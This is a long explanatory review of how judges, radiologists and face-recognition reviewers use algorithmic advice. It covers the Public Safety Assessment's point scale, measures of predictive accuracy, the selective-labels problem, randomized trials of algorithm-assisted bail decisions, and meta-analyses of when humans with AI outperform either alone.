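# Human and AI decision-making in bail, diagnostic imaging and forensic face recognition

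## The three decisions and the tools that advise on them

Courts, hospitals and police forces use software that scores a case and recommends what to do, while a person makes the final decision. A judge in the United States deciding whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail may have a printout of risk scores next to the police file. A radiologist reading screening mammograms, which are X-rays used to find breast cancer, may see a score and coloured marks on the screen. A police employee who searches a database with a photograph of an unknown suspect may get back a list of similar faces.

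*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of deciding: human-alone, where a person decides unaided; human-with-AI, where a person decides after seeing the tool's output; and AI-alone, where the output takes effect automatically. In the bail studies, AI-alone is hypothetical: researchers calculate what would have happened if every recommendation had become the decision. Most buyers hope for complementarity, meaning that human-with-AI does better than either of the others.

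### What a judge decides at a first hearing

In the United States, an arrested person usually comes before a judge soon afterward for a hearing called a first appearance. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical hearing, in which the judge decides whether to release the person until the case ends, and on what conditions. Almost all jurisdictions allow release on only a promise to return to court. Because the person has not been convicted, there is broad agreement that courts should avoid jail at this stage unless release carries a high enough risk.

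Judges usually consider the risk that a defendant will miss a later court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime before the case ends. State laws treat these risks differently. As of 2020, Arizona and Iowa directed judges to consider both, along with other factors, while New York's statute included only the risk of a missed court date.

Nearly 70% of the people in US city and county jails are waiting for trial, according to Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*. They can lose jobs and housing while they wait, and the studies reviewed in the paper found that detained people plead guilty faster and more often than people released before trial.

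Bail hearings vary from place to place. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the site of a randomized trial of a risk tool, a judicial officer called a commissioner makes the decision. The commissioner chooses between a "signature bond", which costs the person nothing, and cash bail, which the person must deposit with the court before leaving jail (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). The commissioner has a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer may add facts about work, family and length of residence, and the prosecutor may add details of the arrest or the criminal record.

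*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied four Utah counties where judges have less information. The judge makes the first decision from files alone, with no hearing and nobody arguing for either side. The file holds the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history the judge finds in an online search and sometimes the output of a risk tool. The decision doesn't fully determine whether the person leaves jail in either place. Some people pay their cash bail the same day, and some who owe nothing stay in jail because immigration authorities or another court have asked the jail to hold them.

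### From nine facts to a recommendation

Nearly two-thirds of US jurisdictions used a pretrial risk tool in 2019, according to a survey cited in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023). One of the most prominent is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development, which drew on about 750,000 cases from about 300 jurisdictions. As of June 2026, dozens of jurisdictions were providing it to judges, according to Imai and colleagues.

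The PSA turns nine facts about age, current charge and criminal history into points. It totals them separately for three outcomes: a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. It does not use race or sex as inputs. The points below come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the project that helps courts adopt the tool.

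| Fact | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2, plus 1 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 for any conviction | 1 | 1 for any conviction |
| Earlier felony conviction | (same point) | 1 | (same point) |
| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
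| Missed court in the past two years | 2 for once, 4 for more | 1 for once, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

A key then converts the totals for missed court and new arrest into scores from 1 (lowest risk) to 6. For missed court, 3 or 4 points give a score of 4, and only the full 7 points give a 6. For new arrest, 5 or 6 points give a 4, 7 or 8 give a 5, and 9 or more give a 6. The violence total becomes a yes-or-no flag, which is "yes" at 4 or more points.

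Suppose a 22-year-old is arrested for shoplifting, with another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year. For missed court, the pending charge adds 1 point, the conviction 1 and the missed date 2, and the total of 4 points gives a score of 4. For new arrest, age adds 2 points, the pending charge 3, the conviction 1 and the missed date 1, and the total of 7 points gives a score of 5. The violence total is 2, so there is no flag. The arithmetic is simple, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand, to prevent mistakes, and tells courts to use software.

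Each locality turns the scores into advice with its own decision table, which matches every pair of scores to a recommendation. The tables differ a lot. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a simplified version of the one Dane County used during its trial. If both scores were below 5, the table recommended a signature bond; otherwise it recommended cash bail. It also recommended cash bail, whatever the scores, for certain serious violent charges, an extradition or a violence flag. The table would have recommended cash bail for the shoplifter above, who scored a 4 and a 5. A year later, at 23, the same person with the same record would lose the 2 points for age and drop to a 4 and a 4, and the table would recommend a signature bond.

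The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* sorts pairs of scores into five risk levels. Both versions of this person fall into level four, for which the recommendation is release with intensive supervision (two meetings and two phone calls a month), not cash bail. The statistical part of the tool is therefore the same everywhere, but local policy determines the recommendation.

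The tool's guidance has moved away from tables like Dane County's, and the county has since changed its table. The sample tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leave out both detention and financial conditions. They omit detention because state and federal law determine who is eligible for it, and the table is used only after a judge has decided on release. They omit financial conditions because these invite constitutional challenges and because adequate studies do not show that they bring people back to court or prevent crime. The guide also warns that a person with no record who is accused of a first-degree violent offence will score very low, so many localities add instructions for particular charges.

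The judge receives a printout or a computer file with the scores, the nine facts, the past events behind those facts and the table's recommendation. The judge is free to ignore all of it.

Simple point scales like this are the norm in criminal justice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and concluded that most risk tools in use rest on older statistical methods. They could identify only one working system built with advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and are rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring. One likely reason older methods remain common is that machine learning gains most on images, sound and text, which contain many complex patterns, whereas a pretrial file contains a handful of facts. Simulations comparing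 the two approaches on crime data have given mixed results. Newer models are also harder to inspect, which probably counts against them. The PSA's weights are public, so a defence lawyer can check every point.

### How well pretrial scores predict

Researchers can compare the scores of people whom judges released with what those people went on to do, and they usually summarize the result as the AUC (area under the curve). For missed court dates, for example, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the published studies. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, the AUCs for six pretrial tools, including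 the PSA, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

Later checks of the PSA have produced results in or somewhat below that range. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research* lists a January 2023 study of Fulton County, Georgia, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.65. The most recent large study, *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), analysed 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico and found an AUC of 0.713 for missed court, 0.678 for new crime and 0.584 for the violence flag. By a convention among criminologists, an AUC above about 0.7 is good and one below 0.64 is poor. Among people who scored 1 for missed court, 90% came to all their hearings, compared with 48.5% of those who scored 6, the worst possible score.

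The violence flag gives a plain yes or no, so it can illustrate the other common measures. About 6% of the New Mexico defendants had a new violent arrest or charge before their case closed. That share of true cases is the prevalence. The flag went up for 1,388 people, and 87.3% of them had no such arrest or charge, so there were roughly 1,200 false positives, or wrong alarms. Among the 9,484 people without a flag, 4.7% had a new violent arrest or charge, so there were about 450 false negatives, or misses. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool or a person detects, and here it was a little over a quarter. Accuracy alone doesn't show how often the flag misses true cases or raises wrong alarms. A rule that flagged nobody would have been right about 94% of the time, compared with about 85% for the actual flag.

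For the New Mexico figures, Severson and colleagues had to drop about four-fifths of the cases they received, in large part because jail records were missing or unreliable. They lacked data on race for 64.6% of the people who remained. They also could not observe what detained people would have done if released. This problem, known as selective labels, affects every validation study.

AUC also measures only how well scores rank people. About 40% of New Mexico cases with a score of 6 for new arrest had a new arrest or charge, compared with 53% in New Jersey, according to a 2019 report on that state's courts. Definitions and follow-up times may differ, but a judge who reads a 6 as a fixed probability would be wrong in at least one of these states. Sometimes the ranking is also very weak. In Dane County, Griffin and colleagues found that people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly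 similar rates.

Every yes-or-no output depends on a threshold, the score at which the answer changes. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The better threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, so no statistic can identify it. Tools that read scans and compare faces require the same choice.

### What imaging software shows, and when

Radiologists have had computer aids for about 30 years. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), writing on behalf of five radiology societies in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, explain that the older programs looked for features engineers had defined by hand, such as a lesion's shape, size or texture. Current tools use deep learning, in which the software learns the relevant patterns from large sets of example images.

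*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a Swedish study, describes what one such tool shows on the screen. A screening exam consists of four images, two of each breast. The software scores suspicious spots from 0 to 100, and the highest score in any of the images is the score for the whole exam. If that score is 10 or more, a coloured mark appears on the suspicious location. To get a yes-or-no answer, the researchers used a threshold of 40, which an earlier study had set so that the software would clear healthy women about as often as the average screening radiologist does. One chest X-ray can show fluid, a collapsed lung or a nodule, so chest X-ray tools typically list several findings, each with a score or a category such as present or absent, and highlight the area concerned.

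Hospitals can bring this output into the work at different points, and the choice affects how it can influence the radiologist:

- During reading. The marks and scores are on the screen while the radiologist looks at the images. This gives the software the most direct influence, because the radiologist may never form an opinion without it.
- After a first reading. The radiologist reaches a view unaided, then opens the software's output and may change the answer. The first opinion stays on record, so a hospital can see what changed.
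- As a second reader. Many European screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. At the Karolinska hospital in Stockholm, where the exams in the Swedish study came from, a flag from either radiologist sent the exam to a discussion in which two radiologists decided together whether to recall the woman for more tests. In this use, the software takes the place of one of the two readers.
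- To sort cases. The software ranks or groups exams before anybody reads them, for instance so that those with high scores get more attention.

The term "second reader" is confusing here, because people in the field also use it for older programs that show their marks after the radiologist has read the images.

Sorting changes how radiologists read images, even though they still read them, because it changes the prevalence of cancer in each pile. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues took 758 old screening exams, half of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, the original radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy ones. Study radiologists who read the same exams without AI, in a single list where cancer was common, recalled 81% and cleared only 67%. They hadn't been told the proportion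 of cancer, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed it and became quicker to flag exams. The study radiologists were not the original ones and had no earlier images to compare, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference, though it is hard to see what else would change both figures so much.

Without AI, the study radiologists took 21 seconds on average per exam, counting only the time until they flagged the exam or let it pass. An earlier study measured about a minute. Learning whether they were right takes far longer, because the researchers counted a woman as healthy only if a cancer registry had no diagnosis for her within two years of the exam. This follow-up also covers interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next screening round.

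### How software compares and searches faces

Face recognition has two uses. One-to-one matching tests whether two images show the same person, as when an airport gate compares a traveller with a passport photo. One-to-many search compares a single image with a whole database.

Both rest on the same operation, which *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes. The software finds the face in an image and converts it into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then compares two vectors, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, to get a similarity score, and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. In the research system that Mueller and colleagues used, scores ran from about −0.1 to 1 and the threshold was 0.3. That system made no mistakes on the 160 pairs in their test, while most people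 get around 70 to 80% of unfamiliar pairs right in standard laboratory tests. The aim in one-to-one matching is to catch mismatches, such as somebody travelling on another person's passport, and their prevalence matters, as it does in screening. In earlier experiments that Mueller and colleagues cite, people missed a quarter of mismatches when half of all pairs were mismatches, and nearly half when only one pair in ten was.

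A search multiplies the chances of error. Suppose that the software wrongly matches two different people only once in 100,000 comparisons. At a passport gate, with one comparison per traveller, that is superb. Run one photograph against a database of a million faces and it makes a million comparisons, so the expected number of wrong matches is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10.

At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, a search of one million faces returns about ten strangers, whether or not the right person is in the database. With 10,000 faces, the expected number is 0.1, or a stranger in roughly one search out of ten. A false match rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the database. This calculation is simplified because it assumes that every stranger is equally likely to pass the threshold. In a real database, the suspect's relatives and people of the same sex, age and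 ethnicity are more likely to pass than a random stranger.

A search returns a candidate list, which ranks the most similar faces for a person to review. Some systems apply no threshold and always return a fixed number of faces, so the list is never empty, even when the suspect is not in the database. The list may go to an examiner, a specialist trained to compare faces for an investigation or a court, or to a reviewer, another member of staff. The task is hard for either of them because the strangers on the list were selected for their resemblance to the suspect. Mueller and colleagues also cite evidence that people and software tend to make mistakes on the same pairs of faces. Police rules commonly treat a match as only a lead.

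After a crime, investigators have one image, often a poor one from a security camera, and a large database of, for example, custody photographs. They can take hours or days to review the candidate list. A live camera system instead compares every passer-by with a short watchlist of wanted people and sends an alert within seconds, and an officer on the street must decide whether to stop somebody who is walking away. The number of comparisons grows quickly here too. Checking 10,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 1,000 takes 10 million comparisons, which would produce about 100 false alerts at the same false match rate. Operators of live cameras therefore need a stricter threshold, which misses more of the people they are looking for.

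### Following the tool and going against it

An override is a decision that goes against the tool's recommendation. Most studies use the word for both harsher and more lenient decisions, but Bechtel and colleagues use it only when a judge is harsher than the recommendation and call the lenient cases "underrides".

Overriding a tool can make a decision better or worse, and so can following it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output when it is wrong and other available information shows that it is wrong. For example, a radiologist might clear an exam with a visible tumour because the software gave it a low score. The term does not cover a judge who follows a wrong score when nothing in the file contradicts it. Brady and colleagues define automation bias more loosely, as a preference for a machine's decisions over human ones, and suspect that fatigue and staff shortages make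 it worse. Under-reliance is the reverse error, rejecting a tool's output when following it would have led to a better decision. Psychologists who study face matching call this disuse.

A court or hospital therefore cannot tell which of these errors it has just from how often its staff override the software. It also needs to know whether the staff or the software was right, and in all three settings that information comes late or for only some cases.

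| | Bail | Breast screening | Police face search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge or commissioner | One or two radiologists, often followed by a joint discussion | A reviewer or examiner picks from the list; an investigator or street officer acts on it |
| What the tool shows | Two scores from 1 to 6, a violence flag, the nine facts and a recommendation | A score from 0 to 100, marks on the image and sometimes a yes-or-no flag | A similarity score with a ranked candidate list, or a live alert |
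| Time available | One hearing, or one look through a file, soon after arrest | From under half a minute to about a minute per exam | Seconds for a live alert; hours or days after the event |
| When the truth becomes known | When the case closes, and only for people who were free in the meantime | Soon after recall if further tests settle it; up to two years later if the woman was cleared | Minutes after a street stop if the person can prove who they are; otherwise when other evidence turns up, and sometimes never |

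## How to measure whether advice improves decisions

A tool can be more accurate than the person it advises and still fail to produce the best decisions, because the result depends on which recommendations the person follows. Take an invented example in which every case has a yes-or-no answer. A person working alone is right 80% of the time, and a tool is right 90% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the tool does equally well on the cases the person gets right and the cases the person gets wrong. Multiplying the two rates gives four groups of cases:

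| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72% | 8% |
| Person wrong | 18% | 2% |

The two disagree in 26% of cases, and in each of those one of them must be right. Someone who always sided with the right one would be correct in 72 + 18 + 8 = 98% of cases, well above either alone.

Now suppose the person cannot tell who is right and sides with the tool in 70% of disagreements. The share of right decisions is

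72 + 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 8 = 87%.

The advice has improved the person's decisions by 7 percentage points, but applying the tool automatically would have been right in 90% of cases, 3 points better than the person with advice. The difference comes from the person's overrides. The person overrides the tool in 7.8% of all cases, rightly in 2.4% and wrongly in 5.4%. Overriding less often would help, but a person who never overrode the tool would only match its accuracy.

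Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that if the tool is more accurate than the person, and the person never abandons an answer on which both agree, complementarity occurs exactly when correct overrides outnumber incorrect ones. The 98% ceiling also depends on the errors being independent. If the person failed on every case that the tool got wrong, choosing perfectly between their answers would give only 90% accuracy. Real errors often overlap, as they do when people and software compare faces.

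### How people handle disagreements

Campagner and colleagues tested their rule on seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. In one set, radiologists looked for knee injuries on MRI scans. They were right in 76% of readings alone and 77% after seeing the answers of a simulated AI, which was right in 80%. At least one of the two was right in about 95% of readings, so the radiologists could have improved much more. But when only the AI was right, they kept their own wrong answer 84% of the time. Overall, they kept their own answer in 440 of the readings where the AI disagreed, and were right in 202 of them, or 46%. This is just below the 50% at which keeping their answer would have done as well as switching to the AI's.

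Complementarity appeared in three of the seven sets, and in all three the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. For the other four, Campagner and colleagues suggest a "dominance trap", in which a strong tool discourages people from correcting it, but their counts fit under-reliance on the AI better. In those four sets, clinicians switched to the AI's answer in only 9 to 15% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong, but kept their own answer in 59 to 84% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right. The study design may have contributed, since people tend to stick to an answer they have already committed to.

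For that reason, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, concentrate on cases where people see the advice before they decide. They also warn against judging decision quality by how often people follow the advice. In the invented example, a training course that led the person to side with the tool 90% of the time instead of 70% would raise accuracy from 87% to 89% without making the person any better at spotting the tool's errors. If the tool were less accurate than the person, the same course would lower accuracy. A study therefore has to report how often people followed good advice and how often they followed bad advice.

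In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) re-analysed a 2021 experiment in which 1,621 people judged the sentiment of texts or solved logic problems with one-way advice from an AI. The assisted group achieved only 21 to 38% of the gain available from always picking the right source. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. In a second data set, where people could converse with a chatbot, they improved even on questions that the chatbot could not solve alone. The 2021 experiment is more relevant here because risk scores, marks on a scan and candidate lists are all one-way advice.

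The design of the advice matters too. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) describes an online experiment in which each person made 25 imaginary hiring decisions, and the way the algorithm chose its recommendations varied. The best version was designed for people who would follow it mainly when they were unsure. People using it did better than both unassisted people and the best algorithm alone, so the recommendations that work best when carried out automatically may not be the best ones to give a person.

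### When the decision hides the outcome

All these comparisons require knowing which answers were right. This is difficult in bail cases because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. The problem is bigger for comparing decisions than for checking risk scores, because the people detained, and so the outcomes missing, differ between ways of deciding.

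The most obvious measure, the share of released people who offend, can be lower for a judge who makes more errors. Suppose a judge releases 750 of 1,000 people, and 200 of them offend, a rate of 27%. A stricter judge releases 500 people from an identical group, and 120 offend, a rate of 24%. The stricter judge has avoided 80 offences but has also detained 170 more people who would not have offended. If both kinds of error count equally, the stricter judge has made 90 more errors.

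Detained people may be riskier than released people with the same record, so researchers can't assume that the detained group would have behaved like the released group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that a judge may have detained somebody because of a gang tattoo, or released somebody who showed remorse, and neither fact is in the data. Some studies instead compare judges who differ in leniency but receive similar cases.

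Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also point out that judges may weigh things other than risk, so a decision to detain doesn't always mean that the judge predicted an offence. They add that arrest records miss many crimes and depend on how heavily the police patrol an area. Missed court dates are a more reliable measure because the court records them itself.

### What a randomized trial can measure

Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that researchers can measure how advice affects errors without knowing the outcomes of detained people. The researchers must choose at random which cases come with advice. Imai and colleagues report that in the Wisconsin trial, court staff gave the judge the PSA printout if the case number ended in an even digit and withheld it if the digit was odd.

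A decision counts as an error if the judge releases somebody who offends (a false negative) or detains somebody who would not have offended (a false positive). In Wisconsin, "release" meant a signature bond and "detain" meant cash bail, whether or not the person paid it. The error rate is

P(released, offence) + P(detained, would not offend).

The records give the first term but not the second. However, everybody who would not offend if released is either released or detained, so

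P(would not offend) = P(released, no offence) + P(detained, would not offend).

Solving this for the missing term and putting it into the error rate gives

error rate = P(would not offend) − P(released, no offence) + P(released, offence).

One unknown remains, P(would not offend). It describes the defendants before the judge decides, so random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. When researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's, this probability cancels out.

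Here are invented figures per 1,000 cases, with N standing for the unknown number who would not offend if released:

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 750 | 740 |
| Released and offended | 200 | 190 |
| Released and did not offend | 550 | 550 |
| Errors | N − 550 + 200 = N − 350 | N − 550 + 190 = N − 360 |

Advice prevents 10 errors per 1,000 cases, so it lowers the judge's error rate by one percentage point, whatever the value of N, the number of people who would not offend if released. The error rates themselves are unknown because they depend on N. N is at least 550, because that many people were released and did not offend, and at most 800, because 200 did offend. The judge's error rate without advice could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 45%.

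The method needs large trials. With 1,000 cases in each group, chance could easily shift the estimated difference by about 7 points in either direction. A simple comparison would need nearly 100,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point. The Wisconsin analysis used 1,891 cases in total and found no significant difference, which does not rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

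The calculation above treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, but Ben-Michael and colleagues allow other weights. Suppose advice prevents 30 false negatives (releasing somebody who offends) per 1,000 cases but adds 20 false positives (detaining a harmless person). The advice improves decisions if the errors count equally, but not if a false positive is twice as bad as a false negative. The break-even point is 1.5 times as bad. Researchers can estimate the changes in errors from the trial, but the weight is a policy choice.

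### What the method assumes

Besides random assignment, the result depends on the advice affecting the defendant only through the judge's decision. If a judge told a defendant their risk score, that might change the defendant's behaviour directly and make the calculation wrong. The advice in one case must also not affect other cases. This is less certain, because the same judge in Wisconsin decided cases with and without the printout. The judge could have learned from the printouts how the tool weighs a record and applied that to the other cases, which would make the two groups of decisions look more alike than they should. Imai and colleagues reduced a related risk by using only each person's first case in the trial period.

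The method doesn't require researchers to know why a judge detained someone, which is its main advantage over filling in the missing outcomes from records. It can also use data from courts that did not randomize the advice, but only if researchers have recorded everything that influenced both who received it and what happened next.

Ben-Michael and colleagues define an error only by what would happen after release. They therefore count cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend if released, including people who would offend whatever the judge decided, even though bail prevents nothing in that group. In their own analysis of the Wisconsin trial, Imai and colleagues separate that group from people who would offend only if released. Separating them requires stronger assumptions about behaviour nobody saw.

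### Why AI-alone is harder to judge

Such a trial has no group in which the tool alone decides cases, so researchers compare the tool's recommendation in each case with the judge's decision. When the two agree, they make the same errors, so any difference in their error rates comes from the cases where they disagree.

If the judge released somebody whom the tool would have detained, the outcome is on record. Suppose this happens in 150 of 1,000 cases, and 45 of those people offend. The tool would have prevented 45 false negatives but added 105 false positives, for 60 more errors than the judge. If the judge detained somebody whom the tool would have released, the outcome is missing. Suppose there are 50 such people. The tool makes 50 fewer errors there if none of them would have offended, and 50 more if all of them would have. Its overall error rate is therefore between 1 and 11 percentage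 points higher than the judge's, so in this example the judge does better whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

The range is narrow when the judge rarely detains people whom the tool would release. In the Wisconsin cases without a printout, this happened about 9% of the time, which alone would give a range about 19 points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow it by combining these cases with those where the judge had a printout, because a judge with advice releases some people whom a judge without it would detain. The same calculation works for tools that the court never used, if researchers can compute what each would have recommended.

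### How the truth comes out in imaging and face recognition

Breast screening has a milder version of the missing-outcome problem. If radiologists recall a woman, further imaging and, if needed, a biopsy (a tissue sample that a pathologist examines) usually show within weeks whether she has cancer. If they clear her, she has no biopsy, but clearing her does not stop a cancer from growing. A missed cancer is usually found later, either between screening rounds (an interval cancer) or at the next round, so researchers can learn the outcome after either decision.

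Biopsy and follow-up don't always show whether a reading was correct. A cancer found between screenings may have been visible on the earlier scan or may have grown since, and only re-examining that scan can suggest which. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, but finding one still counts as a success. Many other imaging studies have no biopsy or follow-up, so they treat agreement among several specialists as the truth. These studies record a false positive when a tool finds a real abnormality that all the specialists missed.

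Randomization helps here too. If a trial randomly assigns women to have their mammograms read with or without AI, the share who have cancer should differ between the groups only by chance. The reading method that detects more cancers is then probably more sensitive, even if the number of missed cancers is not yet known. Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, provide a later check, because there should be fewer of them if screening found more of the cancers that matter.

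In a face-matching experiment, researchers know who is in each photograph, so they can tell whether a decision was correct. Police rarely have that certainty. An investigator may confirm a match through fingerprints, phone records or a confession, or rule it out through an alibi. A conviction is weaker evidence that the match was correct if the match helped to produce it. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a face on the candidate list, the police usually have no reason to investigate that person and may never discover the mistake. Researchers can therefore find some false positives in police records but have little idea how many matches the reviewers missed.

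### What experiments have found on average

When researchers know the right answer to every case, they can directly measure how well humans and AI each perform alone, and how well humans perform with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 such experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine different measures of performance, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

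| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human-with-AI against human-alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Human-with-AI against the better of human-alone and AI-alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, where the human alone was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

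On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Results differed sharply between tasks, even when one research team used the same interface and the same kind of participants. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73% and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

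Arithmetic may explain part of the split. When people are better than the AI, they only have to improve on their own performance, so a few well-chosen changes are enough. When the AI is better, people who start from their own judgment have to close the whole gap before they can improve on the AI.

Which row of the table matters depends on the choices available. If the law requires a judge to decide, AI-alone is not an option, so the useful comparison is between judges with advice and judges without it. A hospital that could let software read some scans by itself also has to compare clinicians who get advice with the software alone.

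The pooled figures are a weak guide to any particular court or hospital, because results varied greatly between experiments and the participants included online workers and students as well as doctors. Publication bias seems unlikely to explain the negative result, since Vaccaro and colleagues would expect it to favour studies in which the combination succeeded. The result is also consistent with a 2021 review, cited by McLaughlin and Spiess, in which people with AI did best in only 16 of 53 articles.

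The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked small samples of the work. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The new analysis also excluded simple predictive models, so the 2024 results remain the closer match for a tool like the PSA.

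Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most experiments gave people no chance to learn when they could trust the AI. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. Berger and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that the average g, measured against the better of the human or the AI alone, was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. Among experiments in which the AI explained its answers, the gap was wider, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

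The evidence that feedback helps is only suggestive, because none of the experiments randomly assigned which participants received it. If Berger and colleagues are right, though, a bail court is a poor place to learn how to use a tool, because judges may hear about released people who offend but never find out which of the people they detained would not have offended.

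## Laboratory experiments on predicting reoffending with a risk score

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can show people descriptions of the same defendants with and without a risk score, then compare both sets of predictions with what the defendants later did. Most of the experiments below use records from Broward County, Florida, where defendants had scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that informs bail, sentencing and parole decisions. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), courts had used it on more than a million people since 1998.

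Participants usually predict whether a defendant will commit another crime within two years. Judges setting bail care about the shorter period until the case ends, so the accuracy figures do not apply directly to bail decisions.

### How well people predict without a score

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions giving a defendant's sex, age, current charge and earlier adult and juvenile offences, and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. A formula using only age and the number of earlier convictions did nearly as well as COMPAS, which has 137 inputs.

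The participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, but judges rarely get such feedback. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, therefore ran new versions of the experiment with 645 people and randomly chose who received feedback. Each person judged 50 cases for $1 plus a bonus of up to $5 for good predictions. They also varied the prevalence of reoffending by asking some participants about any new arrest and others only about a new violent arrest.

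| Share of correct predictions | Any new arrest (prevalence 48%) | New violent arrest (prevalence 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback (last 10 cases) | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Predicting "no arrest" for everyone | 52% | 89% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think feedback probably explains why Dressel and Farid's participants did so well. The table only partly supports this, because people without feedback were still within 3 percentage points of COMPAS on the original question. Feedback made a large difference only when reoffending was rare. The researchers had repeatedly told all participants how rare violent arrests were, but those without feedback still predicted far too many. Bail resembles this harder case, at least for violence, which was also rare among the New Mexico defendants.

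Accuracy is a poor guide when few people reoffend, so Lin and colleagues also compared how well participants and algorithms ranked people by risk. They used records scored with another tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, which covers factors such as employment and drug use. Seeing ten of these factors barely improved participants' rankings, but including them did improve a statistical model's. In one set of records, 9% of people returned to prison. The half that participants rated riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, compared with 50% expected by chance. The tool's riskiest half contained 74%, and the statistical model's contained 80%.

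### What changes when people see the tool's estimate

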